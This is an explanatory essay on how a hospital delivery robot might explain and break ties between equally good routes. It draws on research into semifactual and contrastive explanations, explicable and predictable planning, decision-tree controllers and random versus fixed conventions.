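This answer has to include both sides of the trade-off. The offer at the end also matters more than it did for the two lifts, because the nurse may know how urgent the medicine is.

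If the designers had set the planner to break ties by energy use, the third sentence would instead be "When routes score the same, the planner takes the one that uses less energy, which ruled out the ramp."

#### Lift 1 against the service corridor

"Lift 1 scored 10 points and the service corridor scored 9.8. The corridor is one minute faster but uses 1.2 more units of energy. The difference in score is worth about twelve seconds of travel, so the corridor would have been almost as good."

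Here the planner compared exact scores and chose lift 1 for its 0.2-point advantage, so it would be false to call the choice arbitrary. But some planners treat scores within half a point of each other as equal and pick whichever option comes first on a list. With such a planner, the advantage would not have affected the choice, and the robot should add: "The planner ignores differences of less than half a point, and lift 1 comes first on its list."

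If the robot learned its scores from too few trips, the first sentence would also be unjustified. The robot would do better to say, "The robot has not made enough trips to tell whether lift 1 or the service corridor is better," and then name whatever selected lift 1.

#### Offering the choice

Offering the nurse a choice after she has asked a question takes little effort, but asking her before every delivery would take up her time. Ullmann-Margalit points out that modern life would be much harder to navigate if people tried to choose wherever they now pick. The nurse would gain nothing from being asked which of the two lifts to use. Asking her about the ramp before departure could be worthwhile if deliveries differ in urgency and the robot's settings don't reflect this.

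### "Even if" explanations for learning agents

A *semifactual* is a statement that the outcome would have stayed the same under different circumstances, such as "Even if the robot had taken lift 2, the medicine would have arrived at the same time." In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) present what they describe as the first algorithms for generating such explanations for learning agents. In one of their examples, a farmer learns that the harvest would have been the same with less fertiliser and can therefore save some next time.

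The SGRL-Advance algorithm tries different future actions from the agent's present state, while SGRL-Rewind goes back a few steps and tries different actions from there. Both use an evolutionary search. In the experiments, the search began with 24 sequences of up to three actions, combined and altered them over 25 generations, and kept the ones that did best on the following properties.

| Property | What it measures |
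|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the outcome is the same as in the original state (a strict requirement) |
| Temporal distance | How many actions separate the two states |
| Stochastic uncertainty | How likely the outcome is to stay the same if random events turn out differently |
| Fidelity | How likely the agent's own policy is to take the actions that lead there |
| Exceptionality | How surprising the events along the way are |

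Gajcin and colleagues want explanations in which the outcome nearly changed and unexpected things happened. For example, "Even if your income were twice as high, we would still have rejected your loan" is more informative than the same statement about a lower income. But their printed search formula instead favours outcomes that are unlikely to change and events that are likely to happen. This may be an error in the paper rather than in the program.

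They tested the algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to shoot a dragon that may be hidden behind trees and walls, and in the other it has to cross a frozen lake. The new algorithms found a semifactual for 87% of the states in the first world and all of them in the second. S-GEN, a method designed for ordinary classification programs, found one for 83% and 80%.

#### Varying the state or the action

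In these experiments, the program varies the state while the agent's next action stays the same. For the hospital robot, it might produce "Even if the battery had been half empty, the robot would still have taken lift 1." This could be true, but it makes lift 1 sound like a firm preference and gives the nurse no information about lift 2.

An explanation of a tie must instead change the action and show that the result stays the same. SGRL-Rewind could be adapted for this, since it already tries different earlier actions and its definition allows the outcome to be any function of the state. The program would go back to the pharmacy door, replace lift 1 with each of the other routes, and compare the results upstairs. Which routes count as tied with lift 1 depends on the outcome the designers specify.

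| Outcome that must stay the same | Routes that pass |
|---|---|
| The medicine reaches the ward | Lift 2, ramp, service corridor, outdoor path |
| The trip scores 10 points | Lift 2, ramp |
| The robot arrives at the same time with the same charge | Lift 2 |

The first outcome is too loose. "Even if the robot had taken the outdoor path, the medicine would still have reached the ward" is true, but it leaves out a three-minute delay. The second is suitable for detecting ties, as long as the robot doesn't say the ramp has the same result. Only the third justifies saying that nothing would have changed.

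The fidelity measure could also mislead, because it reflects how good the actions are rather than how often the robot takes them. It converts Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^Q for each action by the sum of e^Q over all actions. For the robot's five routes, this gives about 26% each for the lifts and the ramp, 21% for the corridor and 0.5% for the outdoor path. Lift 2 therefore looks as typical of the robot as lift 1. But if the robot always takes the first route on its list, it never takes lift 2 while lift 1 is available. The measure is still useful for finding ties.

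#### When the effects are uncertain

Two actions with identical effects can still give different results on a particular trip, because only the probabilities have to match. Suppose each lift independently has a one in ten chance that someone holds the door, which adds a minute. The chance that exactly one of the two lifts is delayed is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so on 18% of trips it would be false to say that the medicine would have arrived at the same time by lift 2.

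Gajcin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the program has information about every random event along the path it examines. This is reasonable for rainfall on a farm, which would have been the same whatever the farmer did. But the robot usually can't determine whether someone would have held the door of lift 2. Unless it has a record of that lift, it should say that the two rides had the same *expected* time.

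#### Do semifactuals help people?

Gajcin and colleagues cite psychological research by McCloy and Byrne, who found that semifactuals make an outcome seem more correct and harder to change, and that they may provoke less negative emotion. In a tie, this could help the nurse see, correctly, that the robot wouldn't have brought the medicine sooner by taking lift 2, but it could also mislead her into thinking that the robot had to take lift 1.

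In the paper's own user study, 90 people learned about the dragon-shooting agent from nine examples, each person seeing explanations from one of three methods. They then predicted the agent's next action in new states without explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| S-GEN | 68.62% |
| SGRL-Rewind | 75.00% |
| SGRL-Advance | 77.58% |

The differences were not statistically significant. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether semifactuals helped at all. Participants rated all three kinds above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers call these ratings encouraging, but the midpoint is 3, so a score just above 2.5 would still be slightly negative.

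### When contrastive explanations help

The worked answers compare lift 1 with whichever route the nurse has in mind. People often explain things to each other this way, but some contrastive formats may still be hard to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared two ways of describing an agent's whole policy.

Participants had to predict how an agent would move in a maze. They had first memorised the rule followed by a character called Alice, which was to move up in one half of the maze and down in the other, or stay put if an obstacle was in the way. A *complete* explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every state. A *contrastive* explanation was a tree that gave the agent's action only where it differed from Alice's, and otherwise read "same as Alice".

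The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, which left 51. Each person answered eight questions, four with each kind of explanation. The small trees had four or five endpoints and the large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) |
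| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The last p-value for response time is 0.007 in the main text but 0.00007 in the appendix, and the appendix figure fits the reported test statistic. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

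The contrastive explanations never did significantly better than the complete ones, even when they were about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that participants may have found it tiring to keep Alice's rule in mind. They expect contrastive explanations to do better when the complete version is too large to follow, but they didn't test trees of that size. The results may not apply to people who find such tasks hard, since the researchers excluded about two fifths of their recruits.

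The study isn't evidence against the answers to the nurse, because she asks about one decision rather than a whole policy, and she supplies the foil herself, so she has no unfamiliar rule to memorise. It does suggest that an answer shouldn't make her look up the other half of the comparison. "Same as lift 2" is shorter than "both rides should take eight minutes and use two units of energy", but it helps only if she already knows how long lift 2 takes.

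Neither Narayanan and colleagues nor Gajcin and colleagues examined ties or told participants that an agent's choice was arbitrary. Their results therefore don't show whether a nurse would accept "lift 1 comes first on the list" as an answer, or whether she would trust the robot less for admitting that its choice was arbitrary. She might accept the answer easily because she picks between equivalent things every day, but she might also expect a machine in a hospital to have a reason for everything it does.

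The designers could test this with three groups of staff who watch the robot take lift 1. One group would get no explanation, another would hear that lift 1 was more reliable, and the third would hear that the lifts were equally good and the robot took the first on its list. The designers should then ask each group how much they trust the robot, which lift it should use for an urgent delivery, and how long a delivery would take if lift 1 broke down. Staff who heard that lift 1 was more reliable might trust the robot more but still get both lift questions wrong. The designers would correct this false explanation afterwards.

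## Breaking ties so that the choice is expected or easy to explain

"Lift 1 comes first on the list" may be a true answer, but the list may just be in the order someone typed it. The designers can choose a tie-breaker that gives the nurse a better answer or makes her less likely to ask. They can add a second criterion, match what staff expect, make the robot's next step easy to predict, keep its rule short, or use a random draw or a fixed convention.

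### A second criterion

*Lexicographic* choice works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. The program finds the actions with the highest value Q₁ under the main objective, then chooses the one among them with the highest value Q₂ under a second criterion. These actions all have the same Q₁, so choosing by Q₂ doesn't lower Q₁. For a series of decisions, the program deletes every action that isn't optimal under the main objective, then solves the remaining problem for the second criterion.

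A small bonus added to the score doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose the ramp is closed and the hospital wants to keep the lifts free for porters. A bonus of 0.3 points for avoiding the lifts raises the service corridor's score from 9.8 to 10.1, so the robot takes it and loses 0.2 points on the original objective. With lexicographic choice, the robot still takes a lift, because the corridor isn't in the optimal set.

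Breaking ties by a second criterion also supplies a true reason for the choice. In *Arguing for Decisions*, Bonet and Geffner (2013) define such reasons precisely, using their model from the 1990s, which ranks goals by priority. A goal *justifies* action A over action B if A does better on that goal and the two are equally good on every goal with a higher priority.

In their example, someone has to fetch a newspaper when it might rain. Getting the newspaper matters most, then staying dry, then not having to carry an umbrella. The person can get the newspaper with or without the umbrella, so that goal can't justify either choice over the other. Staying dry justifies taking the umbrella. Similarly, if energy use is the second criterion, it justifies choosing lift 1 over the ramp but not over lift 2.

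Bonet and Geffner also show how the method can fail. In their example, a patient will die without treatment, but the treatment is unlikely to work and has unpleasant side effects. Their model ignores unlikely outcomes, so it treats death as equally likely with or without treatment. This comparison is too coarse and creates a false tie. The model then breaks the tie by avoiding side effects, a less important goal, and so recommends doing nothing.

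The designers risk a similar mistake if they treat near-ties as ties. They may have to do so for a robot with learned values, or the second criterion would almost never apply. Suppose routes A, B and C score 10, 9.6 and 9.2, and routes within half a point of each other count as tied. The second criterion is quietness, and C is the quietest route and A the loudest. If the program compares the routes in pairs, B beats A and C beats B on quietness, but A beats C on score. The winner then depends on the order of the comparisons. To avoid this, the program should compare every route with the best score. Only A and B then count as tied, and the robot takes B, which is quieter but scores 0.4 points lower than A.

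People seem to use something like a second criterion too. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1975 that people choosing between options they had matched in value tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute. If hospital staff care more about time than energy, they may expect the robot to take the faster ramp even if they agree that the ramp and the lift are equally good. Speed would then be a better second criterion than energy.

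### Doing what staff expect

Behaviour is *explicable* if it matches what an observer expects, given the observer's own model of the task. A planner can aim for this by keeping its plan close to the expected one. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) minimises a weighted sum of a plan's cost and its difference from the expected plan:

c(π) + λ δ(π, π_H).

Here c(π) is the cost of plan π, π_H is the plan the person expects, δ is the distance between π and π_H, and λ sets how much that distance matters.

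Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, build the distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan from three measures, which compare actions, causal links between actions, and sequences of states. The action distance is the fraction of distinct actions across both plans that appear in only one of them. If staff expect "load, lift 2, unload" and the robot plans "load, lift 1, unload", two of the four distinct actions appear in only one plan, so the action distance is 0.5.

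The table uses this distance alone, with λ set to 1.

| Route staff expect | Cost plus distance if the robot takes it | Lowest cost plus distance of any other route | Loss if the robot conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Service corridor | 10.2 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Outdoor path | 14 | 10.5 | 4 |

The robot takes the expected route in the first two cases but not the third. Taking the expected lift doesn't lower its score, whereas taking the corridor lowers it by 0.2 points. With λ below 0.4 the robot would not take the corridor, and with λ above 8 it would even take the outdoor path. The designers can avoid any loss by using the distance only to choose among the tied routes. But if staff expect the corridor, all three tied routes are equally far from it by this measure, so the designers need another way to choose one.

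Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on a simulated self-driving car. They asked 20 licensed drivers to mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and trained a program to predict these ratings from the plan distances. The planner then used the predictions to find plans for 13 new problems. In six problems the explicable plan was as efficient as the optimal one, and in the other seven it was less efficient. Ten people rated the explicable plans higher on average in all 13.

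One of their examples is a pure tie. To change lanes, the car has to steer left in three steps and turn on its indicator. A plan that turns the indicator on last contains the same actions as one that turns it on first, so the two plans have the same cost. Other drivers expect the indicator first, but a planner that minimizes only cost might return either plan.

An unexpected plan can also reveal that the objective is incomplete. In a second experiment, a delivery robot could save a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device on one tray. People expected separate trips because the drink might spill, so every explicable plan that involved drinks scored worse on the robot's objective than the optimal plan. If that objective leaves out the risk of a spill, the extra trip looks like only a concession to people's expectations. Designers should find out why people expect something different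 before treating the difference as a misunderstanding.

#### Conforming or explaining

The robot can also take the unexpected route and correct the belief that made it surprising. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, combine the two approaches in a planner called MEGA. It searches for a plan π and a set of corrections E that make the plan optimal in the user's model, and minimises

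|E| + α |C(π) − C\*|.

|E| is the number of corrections, C(π) − C\* is the extra cost of the plan in the robot's own model, and α is the weight on that cost. A small α produces plans that people already expect. A large α produces cheaper plans with longer explanations.

Suppose the nurse wrongly believes that both lifts take ten minutes, and the ramp is closed. She expects the robot to use the corridor. Taking the corridor needs no correction but loses 0.2 points, so it scores 0.2α. Taking lift 1 loses no points but needs one correction, so it scores 1. MEGA selects the option with the lower score, which is the corridor if α is below 5 and lift 1 if it is above 5.

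If the ramp is open, it is the best route in the nurse's model and one of the best in the robot's. The robot can take it without correcting the nurse's model or accepting a worse route, so the ramp scores zero whatever the value of α. A program that first picked lift 1 and then looked for an explanation would miss the ramp.

The faster version of MEGA that the researchers used in their tests can miss it too. For each version of the user's model, the program examines only the first optimal plan it finds. If the robot can't carry out that plan, the program moves on, even when another plan that is equally good in the user's model would have worked. This may lead to an unnecessary correction.

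In the user study, 27 people acted as commanders of a search-and-rescue robot. They saw its planned path on a map that might be outdated, judged whether the path was optimal, and could give up a few points to get an explanation.

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully explicable | None | 16 |

The average plan cost was almost three times as high when the robot conformed completely to expectations as when it followed its best plan. The averages come from different numbers of problems (124, 25 and 40), so the comparison is rough. Participants asked for fewer explanations of explicable plans, but still asked for one almost a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the game's penalties for wrong answers and to how hard it was to work out the best path. A nurse could likewise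 question an expected route because she isn't sure it is the best one.

#### Limiting the loss

In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang extend explicable planning to learning agents. They show people pairs of behaviours, ask which one was more expected, and learn a reward from the answers. The agent then maximises its ordinary return minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of its behaviours and the probabilities the person expects.

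In a tie, this measure can penalise an agent for being more regular than people expected. Suppose staff think the robot is equally likely to take lift 1, lift 2 or the ramp. If it chooses each with equal probability, the divergence is zero. If it always takes lift 1, the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.1. Gong and Zhang intend the score to fall when a behaviour is either more or less likely than expected. But a designer who wants staff to be able to predict the robot's route would not want to discourage regularity.

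The weight λ also does not limit the loss to a fixed amount. If staff gave every route except the outdoor path a probability of zero, the divergence for each of those other routes would be infinite. The robot would then take the outdoor path for any positive λ and lose 4 points.

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, let the designer set a bound that the behaviour must meet, however strongly people expect something else. For the hospital robot, a minimum score of 9.5 would allow the corridor but not the outdoor path. A minimum of 10 would allow only the tied routes, so meeting people's expectations wouldn't lower the score. Their exact method returns a *Pareto set*, which contains the policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. If the set has several members, the designers need another rule to select one. A faster method finds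 a single member. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, adapt the approach to learning and try to limit the safety risk both during and after training.

All these methods depend on an estimate of what people expect. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) points out that earlier work on explicable planning assumed a fixed human model, although people revise their expectations as they watch a robot. If the hospital robot takes lift 1 every day, staff will probably come to expect lift 1, even if they first expected a different one.

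### Making the next step easy to foresee

Behaviour is *predictable* if an observer can foresee the next steps. If staff think both lifts are equally good, either choice is explicable but not predictable, because nobody can tell which lift the robot will take.

One earlier definition treats a path as more predictable the higher its value. By that standard, all tied routes are equally predictable, so it can't break a tie. Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, instead count how often an observer would guess the next action wrongly. They assume that the observer knows the task and, when several actions are equally good, guesses one of them at random with equal chances. If n actions tie for best in state s, the probability of a correct guess is

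pred(a | s) = 1/n if a is one of the best actions, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives a reward of pred(a | s) − 1 at each step, so maximising the total minimises the expected number of wrong guesses.

At the pharmacy, each of the three tied routes has a one in three chance of being guessed, so only later steps can break the tie. Suppose the ramp leads to a waiting area that the robot can cross in two equally good ways, while the lifts open onto a corridor with only one best way to the ward. The expected number of wrong guesses is then 2/3 for either lift and 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, for the ramp. The robot should therefore take a lift, but this rule gives no reason to prefer one lift to the other.

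#### Predictable and legible behaviour can conflict

Behaviour is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can infer it early. The usual formal definition uses Bayes' rule. After the agent takes action a in state s, the observer's probability for goal g is

P(g | s, a) = P(g) π_g(a | s) / Σ P(g′) π_g′(a | s),

where P(g) is the probability before the action, π_g(a | s) is the probability that an agent with goal g would take that action, and the sum covers all possible goals g′. A legible action gives the true goal a high probability.

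Suppose the robot also delivers to a laboratory upstairs that the ramp doesn't reach. A porter at the pharmacy thinks the ward and the laboratory are equally likely destinations. He expects a robot bound for the ward to take each tied route with probability 1/3, and one bound for the laboratory to take each lift with probability 1/2.

If the robot takes lift 1, the probability he assigns to the ward falls to (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. If it takes the ramp, he knows it is going to the ward. The ramp is therefore more legible, but a nurse who already knows the destination can predict the robot's steps more easily if it takes a lift. The designers have to decide which of these people needs the information more. A screen on the robot showing its destination would remove the conflict.

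*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the framework to observers who see only part of what happens, and to goals that may change during a task. The first extension would apply to a porter who sees the lift doors close but not where the robot gets out.

#### Testing predictability on people

Lepers and colleagues also asked 20 people to predict a robot's next move at every step through seven mazes. One robot chose at random among the best moves, one always followed a fixed order of directions when moves tied, and one minimised the modelled observer's errors. The researchers excluded one person who responded very slowly. The table gives the average total number of wrong predictions per person across the mazes.

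| Robot's rule | Largest maze | Other six mazes | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 12.8 | 19.3 | 32.1 |
| Fixed order | 10.1 | 7.1 | 17.2 |
| Predictable policy | 2.3 | 8.0 | 10.3 |

The paper's totals (30.5, 16.4 and 9.7) are about 5% lower than the sums of its results for the separate mazes, possibly because someone divided the totals by 20 people instead of 19.

The predictable policy and the fixed order were both much easier to predict than the random draw. But the predictable policy beat the fixed order overall only because of the largest maze, which the researchers had designed so that knowing the fixed order would help little. On the other six mazes, the fixed order did slightly better. People quickly learned the fixed order, but the model of the observer doesn't include this learning. It predicted about 24 errors for the fixed order, and people made about 17.

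For the hospital, this is good evidence that a simple convention may be enough at a single junction with two lifts. A robot that crosses many open areas would benefit more from planning for predictability. Of the 19 people in the final ranking, 11 found the predictable policy easiest to anticipate, 7 the fixed order and 1 the random draw.

Lepers and colleagues didn't restrict the predictable policy to the shortest paths. It took two extra steps in two of the seven mazes to avoid open rooms, and participants often found its first move surprising. The designers could restrict the policy to optimal actions, but that would rule out these detours and might remove some of its advantage.

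The method can fail completely if observers predict the robot's next *position* instead of its next action, because standing still can then be the most predictable behaviour. Suppose a door opens on only one attempt in ten. The observer will predict each time that the robot stays where it is, and will be wrong once, when the door finally opens. A robot that never tries the door avoids even that one error, but it also never delivers the medicine. Lepers and colleagues prove that predicting actions avoids this problem under their assumptions about the task. Designers who want to predict positions can add a penalty for each step.

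### Choosing the shortest rule

Staff can foresee the robot's choices most easily if they can remember its whole rule. A *permissive controller*, like a set-valued policy, can permit several actions in a state, so the designers can choose among them to make the rule as short as possible. *dtControl* (2020) describes a tool that turns controllers into decision trees. When several actions are permitted, the tool can keep the set as a single label, pick the smallest control input (such as the gentlest acceleration), or use a method called MaxFreq, which favours the actions that are permitted most often and aims for the smallest tree.

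Suppose either lift may be out of service.

| Lift 1 | Lift 2 | Tied routes | First on the list | Permitted most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Lift 1, lift 2, ramp | Lift 1 | Ramp |
| Working | Broken | Lift 1, ramp | Lift 1 | Ramp |
| Broken | Working | Lift 2, ramp | Lift 2 | Ramp |
| Broken | Broken | Ramp | Ramp | Ramp |

A tree that keeps all the sets needs seven nodes (three tests and four endpoints). A tree for list order needs five (two tests and three endpoints). The third rule needs only one node, "take the ramp", because the ramp is permitted in every row. All the resulting trips score 10.

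The nurse could learn this rule quickly. If she asks why the robot didn't take lift 1, it can tell her that the routes tie and that the designers chose the ramp because it works in every case. That truly explains the rule, but it doesn't make the ramp better on this trip. The robot also uses twice as much energy on the ramp as in a lift. If the hospital later closes the ramp at night, the shortest rule may change, and staff would then have to learn a new one.

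Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, according to *dtControl 2.0* (2021), so the tool uses a faster method that may not find it. The paper also warns that choosing one permitted action in each state can break a guarantee that the goal will be reached. Suppose the robot only has to reach the ward eventually, with no penalty for time. In each of two halls, it may drive on to the ward or cross to the other hall, because it can still reach the ward from there. "Always cross to the other hall" is a very short rule, but a robot that follows it never arrives. This can't happen with the delivery robot's usual objective, because each crossing takes time and so isn't optimal.

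The program can also leave the choice open and use trees only to describe it. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a *shield*, a component that blocks unsafe actions. The method generates a small tree for the agent's current situation that shows which actions are allowed and why the others are unsafe. In the paper's experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. Such a tree could show a nurse that both lifts were allowed, but it would not explain why lift 1 was chosen.

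### Random draws and fixed conventions

A random draw is the weakest answer to the nurse's question, "why lift 1 rather than lift 2?", so the designers should have a good reason to use one. Fairness, wear and security are possible reasons, but only security clearly requires randomness.

Suppose two wards often order medicine at the same moment, and visiting either one first scores the same. If the planner breaks the tie alphabetically, ward B always waits. A fair draw gives each ward an equal chance, but in about 11% of ten-day periods one ward would come first on at least eight days. Taking turns puts each ward first on exactly five days, and the robot can explain that it is visiting ward B first because ward A went first yesterday. Alternating between the lifts also spreads wear evenly, and staff can still predict which lift comes next.

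Taking turns doesn't work against someone who exploits the pattern. If a thief wants to steal medicine and can wait on only one route, the thief can work out where to wait from any regular order. The table shows the result if the robot picks a route at random, with equal chances for each.

| Routes in the draw | Thief's chance of choosing the right route | Average loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| Lift 1 only | 100% | 0 |
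| Both lifts and the ramp | 33% | 0 |
| The same three and the corridor | 25% | 0.05 |
| All five | 20% | 0.84 |

Choosing randomly among the tied options gives most of this protection without making the result worse. Adding the corridor makes the result only slightly worse, but adding the outdoor path loses far more than it gains. The draw must also be hard to guess, so the program shouldn't reuse the same random seed every morning.

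*Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) studies this trade-off for whole paths. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In one test, an agent had to reach a target among 200 states while avoiding three unsafe ones, and the researchers compared its chance of success with how well an observer could predict its path. The new method used randomness in the environment as well as in the agent's actions, and its paths were at least as unpredictable as those from an older method that randomised only the actions. The hospital robot could do something similar by choosing routes on which delays vary, provided the delays don't make the delivery worse on average.

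Without an adversary, a fixed convention is usually better. Engineers looking for a fault can repeat a trip exactly, and staff can learn where to expect the robot. The convention should be a written rule, such as "the working lift with the lowest number", so that it doesn't change when someone edits the list of lifts. The robot can then tell the nurse that the lifts are equally good and that it uses lift 1 by convention.

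A convention that works for one robot can cause delays when several follow it. If five robots leave the pharmacy together and the rule sends them all to lift 1, four have to wait while lift 2 stands empty. Once the planner counts the waiting time, their routes are no longer equally good. The designers could give each robot its own preferred lift and write that lift's number on the robot's side, where the nurse can see it.
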